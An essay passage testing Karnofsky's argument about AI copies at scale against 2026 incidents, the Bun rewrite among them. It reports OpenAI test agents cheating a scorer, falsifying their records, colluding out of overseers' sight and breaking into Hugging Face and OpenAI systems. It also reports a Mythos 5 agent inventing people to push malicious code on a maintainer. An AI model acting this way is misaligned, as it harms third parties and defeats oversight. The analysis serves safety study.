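Large numbers also make a plot easier to discover. If each of 1,000 conspirators has a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away, somebody almost certainly will. Fallibility is therefore a real obstacle to Karnofsky's army. How much it protects us depends on whether people understand what they have discovered and can act before the damage is done.

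### Two hundred years of work in a week

Karnofsky says little about speed, but it multiplies the effect of numbers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system that is as able as one good employee, each at ten times human speed. In a week they do

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 person-weeks

of work, or about 190 person-years. A manager who reviewed their work every Monday would each time face as much of it as 190 people produce in a year.

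Few projects would go 10,000 times faster, though, because some steps have to wait for others. If there are *n* copies working at *v* times human speed, a project takes

time = *W* + *S*/*v* + *P*/(*nv*),

where *P* is the work that the copies can share out, *S* is the work that they must do one step after another, and *W* is the time they spend waiting for something outside their control, such as a delivery or a court hearing. If all 10,000 person-weeks can be shared out, the project takes one week. If just 1 percent of the work has to be done in order, it takes 11 weeks. Add 20 weeks of waiting and it takes 31. Using a million copies instead of 1,000 would then save less than a week.

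Copies of an AI could easily divide up the work of searching thousands of programs for faults or writing to thousands of people, but they could not so easily divide up building a factory or winning someone's trust over several months. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger for harm done through computers than for the part of his scenario in which the copies manufacture robots and weapons. The slower tasks would also give people more time to notice what was happening.

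### The rewrite of Bun

The same multiplication can be useful. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript software. In July 2026 its creator, Sumner (2026), described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and that he had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

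Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. According to a passage quoted in *The Rustification of Bun*, Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite them, with no time for other improvements. With about 50 Claude workflows, the rewrite took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at customer prices. If his estimate was right, the work went about 33 times faster in calendar time.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner supervised the work. When the translation went too slowly, he split it into four parts and put 16 copies of Claude on each. Every batch of changes had to pass two reviews that looked for faults. The 64 copies finished translating in about two days, but the code would not yet compile into a working program. Sumner then had Claude go through it one component at a time and fix about 1,600 errors, which took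 another 12 hours. The whole rewrite took 11 days, so even instant translation would have left about nine days of work.

Sumner says that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of any public release. This finding supports the claim that the new version is in use, but it can't show how many faults remain.

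The agents made plenty of mistakes, but fixing them took less than a day because the compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, acted as a verifier. The mistakes therefore did little to limit the benefit. Error may do just as little to limit harm in computer attacks, because an attacker can also check whether each attempt to break in worked. If nobody is watching, a thousand failures may have no consequences for the attacker.

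### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

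The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each task is to break into a piece of software and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of others in a service they all used to fetch software, and one began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

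The agents wanted passing scores on the impossible tasks, as is clear mainly from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. One agent organised hundreds of others to look for ways round this check. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to find out something useful to the rest.

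Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither report describes a wish to damage Hugging Face for its own sake.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including every central coordinator that the investigators had identified. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. This set off an alarm on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging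 Face.

### What error did in the attack

Error helped cause the attack. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents obtained their flags, so the flags they already had would have passed. An agent that understood this could have submitted its flag and stopped. That would still have been cheating, but the agents would have had no reason to break into another company.

Errors also limited what the agents achieved. They duplicated each other's work, interfered with each other and crashed some of their own runs. In the period the investigators studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, but the agents were probably much better than an ordinary person at finding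 security holes, so one can't tell how much of their success came from their numbers and how much from their skill.

The first half of the reassuring argument held up well, since the agents' blunders exposed them more than once. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the service they were using, and it broke down. OpenAI's security team found that the agents had taken control of the service. The team closed the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. But the people who dealt with the breakdown did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were cooperating.

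OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after it knew what to look for.

Human plots often fail because someone involved has a conscience. Some of the agents did refuse to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO", it took this as permission.

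### The maintainer who said no

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI models can do. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times, using agents based on seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

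In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts did real harm, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alarm.

The agent targeted the wrong people partly because it made mistakes while trying to solve the challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that coincidental matches led it to mistake two developers with no connection to the test for legitimate targets. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But AISI says that in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed.

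"Error" probably doesn't fully describe what happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A man who knows, when asked, that a wallet belongs to a stranger, but pockets it on the grounds that it is probably his, has not simply made a mistake. If ignorance were the only problem, a better-informed model would stop, but Mythos 5 apparently had the information already.

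This incident is the best evidence for the reassuring argument. The agent was clumsy enough for people to see through it, its attempt to get round a restriction set off AISI's alarm, and the ordinary safeguard of one person checking another's code worked. Yet AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. The danger also grows with the number of attempts. If maintainers caught 99 percent of them, a single attempt would probably fail, but about ten out of a thousand would succeed.

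### When the makers are wrong

The makers' mistakes may be a source of danger rather than a reason to expect less from their machines. People can misstate what they want or misjudge what they have built, and a capable machine may then do great harm while working exactly as designed. Wiener worried about this in the case of a machine that wins a war game on points.

OpenAI gives a harmless example from about ten years ago. A program learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. It never finished the race, because it could earn more points by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of thing "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher did not intend.

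A similar mistake may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. During training, OpenAI rewarded agents for results, and some cheated to get them. One was supposed to recreate a piece of software but copied the original and earned a high reward. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during a training run that helped to produce the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve hard problems without giving up, but got agents that kept going when they should have stopped.

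Unsolved tasks made this persistence worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may have been solvable, but the figures suggest that much of the trouble started with agents that had no honest way to succeed and had not learned to report it.

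People also misjudged what the machines could do. AISI had given its agents open internet access because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider this soon enough. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and the connection was real. Claude's false belief in those cases came from its instructions, so the error began with people.

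Fallible people have always built dangerous things, and aircraft became safe because engineers investigated crashes and changed their designs. AI developers are trying to do the same, and they can correct some of their mistakes quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training and found that, in a version of the same test, its models tried to compromise systems over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its customers' version.

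People can learn from accidents only while the accidents are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but it might come true. If models improve faster at hiding their actions than people do at spotting them, accidents that people notice will become rarer while the danger remains.

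### How much a few incidents can tell us

The incidents show that fallible agents can cooperate without permission and attack real organisations, but not how often they do. AISI recorded unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs of Mythos 5 and one of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions are not a reliable guide to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them.

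Searches of larger records suggest that severe incidents are rare. Anthropic scanned a large body of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but a model reviewing a similar model's transcripts may miss what that model missed.

We also know only about the incidents that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the clumsier ones. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300 from the OpenAI test, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases they saw were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

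The incidents also test only part of Karnofsky's scenario. The AI copies in it would have to pursue a common goal for months or years while they acquired money, property and allies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for a few days to pass a test. But the incidents don't show that people can always bring such a group under control, since the investigators still don't know why so many of those agents stopped at once on 12 July.
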